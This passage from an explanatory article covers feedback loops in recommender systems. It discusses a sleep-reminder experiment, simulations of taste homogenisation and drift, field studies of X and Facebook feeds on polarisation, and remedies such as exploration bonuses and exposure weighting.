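This fraction rose in almost every category. Luo and colleagues found that it did not rise significantly more in categories close to celebrity entertainment, as it should have if the reminders had worked as advertising. They conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. Time spent on live streams, which the feed's ranking does not control, did not change. This suggests that the celebrities had not made people fonder of the app as a whole.

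Habit is harder to rule out. Someone who stays up until 2 a.m. for a week may keep doing so, and the ranking takes the time of day into account. If treated users were awake later for any reason, more of their daily feed would come from what the platform shows at night, so the mix of categories could change even if the system had learned nothing new about their tastes. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

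In a further experiment, the platform could boost a reminder for two groups and delete all of one group's responses to it from the training data and viewing history. If late-night use stayed equally high in both groups, learning from those responses could not be the cause.

### A better match or more harm

Luo and colleagues read the result partly as the correction of an earlier error. In their formal model, a user has an ideal share θ of some kind of content, and the platform shows a share λ. The quality of the match is

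1 − (θ − λ)².

Suppose the ideal share of this content is 0.5 and the platform shows 0.2. Because the user rarely sees the content, ordinary behaviour reveals little about their preference for it and moves the platform's estimate only to 0.26. The model penalises changes to the feed, so the platform ignores any shift smaller than, say, 0.1. The campaign produces more informative responses, which move the estimate to 0.38. The platform then updates the feed, and match quality rises from 0.91 to 0.99.

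The model also assumes that people watch more when recommendations match them better. It can explain why use rose, but it cannot show that anyone benefited, because it treats greater use and benefit as the same thing. The data cannot distinguish them either, because the woman who could not look away from diet videos would also watch a larger fraction of what she received.

Late-night viewing is a particularly poor measure of benefit, because a night-shift worker may be glad of better videos while someone who has to get up at six may regret the extra viewing. The platform started the campaign because it considered heavy late-night use unhealthy, so the campaign failed by the platform's own standard. The experiment did not measure sleep or well-being, and Luo and colleagues draw no conclusion about the effect on welfare.

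A platform could ask a random sample of both groups the next morning whether they were glad they had kept watching. The answers can conflict with usage figures. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rankings on three platforms and found that people spent about 20 seconds more per day on X, while an index of their experiences across social media became slightly worse.

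### Two early simulations

Simulations shaped the debate about feedback loops long before this experiment, and their results depend heavily on what they assume about people.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 people whose tastes never changed. In each round, each person chose one item they had not chosen before. They estimated each item's value almost correctly but favoured items near the top of the list, because the simulation multiplied their estimate for the item in position n by n^−0.8. An item worth 0.5 in tenth place therefore counted as 0.08 and lost to an item worth 0.1 in first place.

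When the recommender trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to normal. When it retrained after every round, their choices grew more and more alike, beyond what their tastes justified, without making the items any more useful to them. Users whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours' generally benefited least. Two algorithms could make users' choices equally alike but differ in how much they concentrated attention on a few items.

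*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite assumption, that recommendations change tastes. In the typical case, a click on an item strengthens the user's interest in it, and an ignored recommendation weakens it by the same amount. A user with an interest of 0 clicks half the time, so on average their interest stays the same. At an interest of 1 the user clicks 73 per cent of the time, so interest tends to rise, while at −1 the user clicks 27 per cent of the time and it tends to fall.

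Under this rule, interests drift towards extremes even if the system recommends items at random, and the recommender only affects how fast. With 100 items and five recommendations per step, every system except the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the strongest interests to five items. A system that knew the user's interests perfectly caused faster drift than one that had to learn them. If real tastes follow such a rule, more accurate recommendations can therefore make the problem worse.

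In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, users' tastes stay the same and the record misrepresents them, while in the one by Jiang and colleagues, the record may be accurate but the tastes have changed.

Newer simulations show more mixed effects. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied but reduced variety across the population and concentrated demand on a few popular items. For example, if a jazz fan and a metal fan each start buying the same pop hits, their collections become both broader and more alike.

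In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach repeatedly retrained eight personalised algorithms on four datasets of films, music and shopping. Some algorithms reduced diversity and increased the bias towards popular items over time. The simulated users picked one of 30 recommended items at random and nearly always liked it. Real users would reject some of these items, which could slow the feedback loop.

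### What happens to real users

Tests with scripted TikTok accounts have shown how quickly consistent viewing can fill a feed with one topic, but they cannot show whether the feed changes people's opinions. To measure effects on people, researchers have altered volunteers' feeds.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their views on policy and current events more conservative. For example, 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching users in the other direction had no comparable effect.

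The accounts people follow may explain the difference. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, and they continue to follow those accounts after the algorithm is turned off unless they remove them. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, although this estimate comes from a small subgroup. But the two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves, so they may also differ in ways that the researchers could not measure.

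During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on polarisation. Other tests on Meta's platforms, which removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources, also found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues argue that such tests may come too late, because the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow. Their own study also did not find that the algorithm increased affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about its opponents.

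The algorithm changed what people saw. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological versions of each participant's feed. Posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common in the algorithmic version, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. The algorithm shows people posts that already have many likes, and people can only like posts they see, so this feedback loop may account for part of the gap.

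Stray and colleagues tested whether different rankings could reduce polarisation. Their browser extension changed the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants received either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as favouring constructive posts or adding news from a range of reliable outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

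The effect is small, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, so the finding is more likely to be due to chance. But an earlier ten-day experiment on X, which moved hostile partisan posts down the feed, found a similar shift of 2.1 points. The extension also could not change the feeds on participants' phones, where most people use social media. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might adapt what they post, which an experiment on a few thousand volunteers cannot measure.

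There is less evidence on whether real users become more alike. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which the range of films people were recommended and watched narrowed over time. The study had no randomised comparison, and people's tastes may narrow without any recommender. In experiments so far, real feeds have changed much less than simulated ones. This may be partly because people also find things through friends, searches and other apps, and because platforms constantly add new items. Most experiments have also lasted only weeks or months, whereas a platform may retrain its model thousands of times over several years.

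### Random exploration

Exploration means showing some items to learn how people respond, even if the system does not expect those items to do best. It breaks the part of the loop in which an item gets no responses because nobody sees it.

One method, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Jiang and colleagues used, an item's score at step t is

average response + √(2 ln(1 + t(ln t)²) / T),

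where T is the number of times the user has seen the item. At step 1,000, an item with a response rate of 30 per cent after 100 showings scores 0.30 + 0.46 = 0.76. An item with a rate of 10 per cent after 20 showings scores 0.10 + 1.04 = 1.14, so the system shows the second one again to find out more.

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, exploration stopped interests from drifting only when the catalogue also kept growing, so that no item had to appear again and again. Adding a little noise to a perfectly accurate recommender could speed up the drift, because the recommender then came across items whose appeal grew faster than that of its current choices. More noise slowed the drift again.

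Platforms can use exploration to measure a population's tastes much more easily than one person's. Suppose a platform picks 1 per cent of the 400 videos it shows each user a day at random, and wants to distinguish a response rate of 6 per cent from one of 5 per cent in each of 38 categories. It needs about 8,000 showings per category, which 76,000 users could supply in a day but a single user would take about 200 years to supply. To learn individual tastes, platforms have to combine exploration with what they know about similar people.

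The sleep reminder is also a reason to be cautious about this remedy. Luo and colleagues call the campaign "forced exploration" and suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover hidden tastes. If they are right about the cause, the campaign did reveal hidden tastes, and people stayed up later as a result. Exploration can correct wrong predictions about what people will watch, but it can't correct the assumption that they want whatever they watch.

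### Correcting for past exposure

Another remedy is to account for how often the system showed each item. In the earlier example, a false boost raised one type of video from 10 to 20 per cent of the feed. Out of 10,000 recommendations, that type appears 2,000 times and gets a response 6 per cent of the time, or 120 responses. Other videos appear 8,000 times and get a response 5 per cent of the time, or 400 responses. A system that only counts responses gives the boosted type 120 out of 520, or 23 per cent, of the next feed.

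If the platform knows that the type should have had 10 per cent, it can weight each response by the intended share divided by the actual share. Each of the type's responses then counts as 10/20, for a total of 60, and each of the others counts as 90/80, for a total of 450. The type's next share is 60/510, or 11.8 per cent, the same as it would have been without the boost.

The same weighting can amplify rare mistakes. If a kind of video appeared once in 1,000 recommendations and should have appeared ten times, each response to it counts tenfold, including an accidental click. Capping the weights limits this problem but leaves some of the old bias. If the system never showed an item, there are no responses to weight, so correction needs some exploration.

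In a simulation test they describe as preliminary, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make recommendations more useful and users' choices less alike. Weighting is suited to the problem they simulated, in which the record misrepresents stable tastes. It would not reverse the drift that Jiang and colleagues describe, because in that case the extra exposure has changed what people like.

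Platforms can also correct the list instead of the data. Holzleitner and colleagues tested two methods that reorder each list after the model ranks it. One gives more room to less popular items, and the other matches the mix of popular and obscure items to the user's own history. With suitable settings, the benefits lasted through repeated retraining. Because these methods counteract a bias towards popular items whatever its cause, they would also hold back an item that had become popular on its merits.

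Correcting for exposure depends on good records. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to log what the recommender was doing alongside what users did. This would have been easy for the sleep reminder, since the platform knew which users had received the bonus and when. With bought likes, a platform doesn't know how much of an item's exposure was undeserved, so it would have to identify the fake likes before correcting for them.
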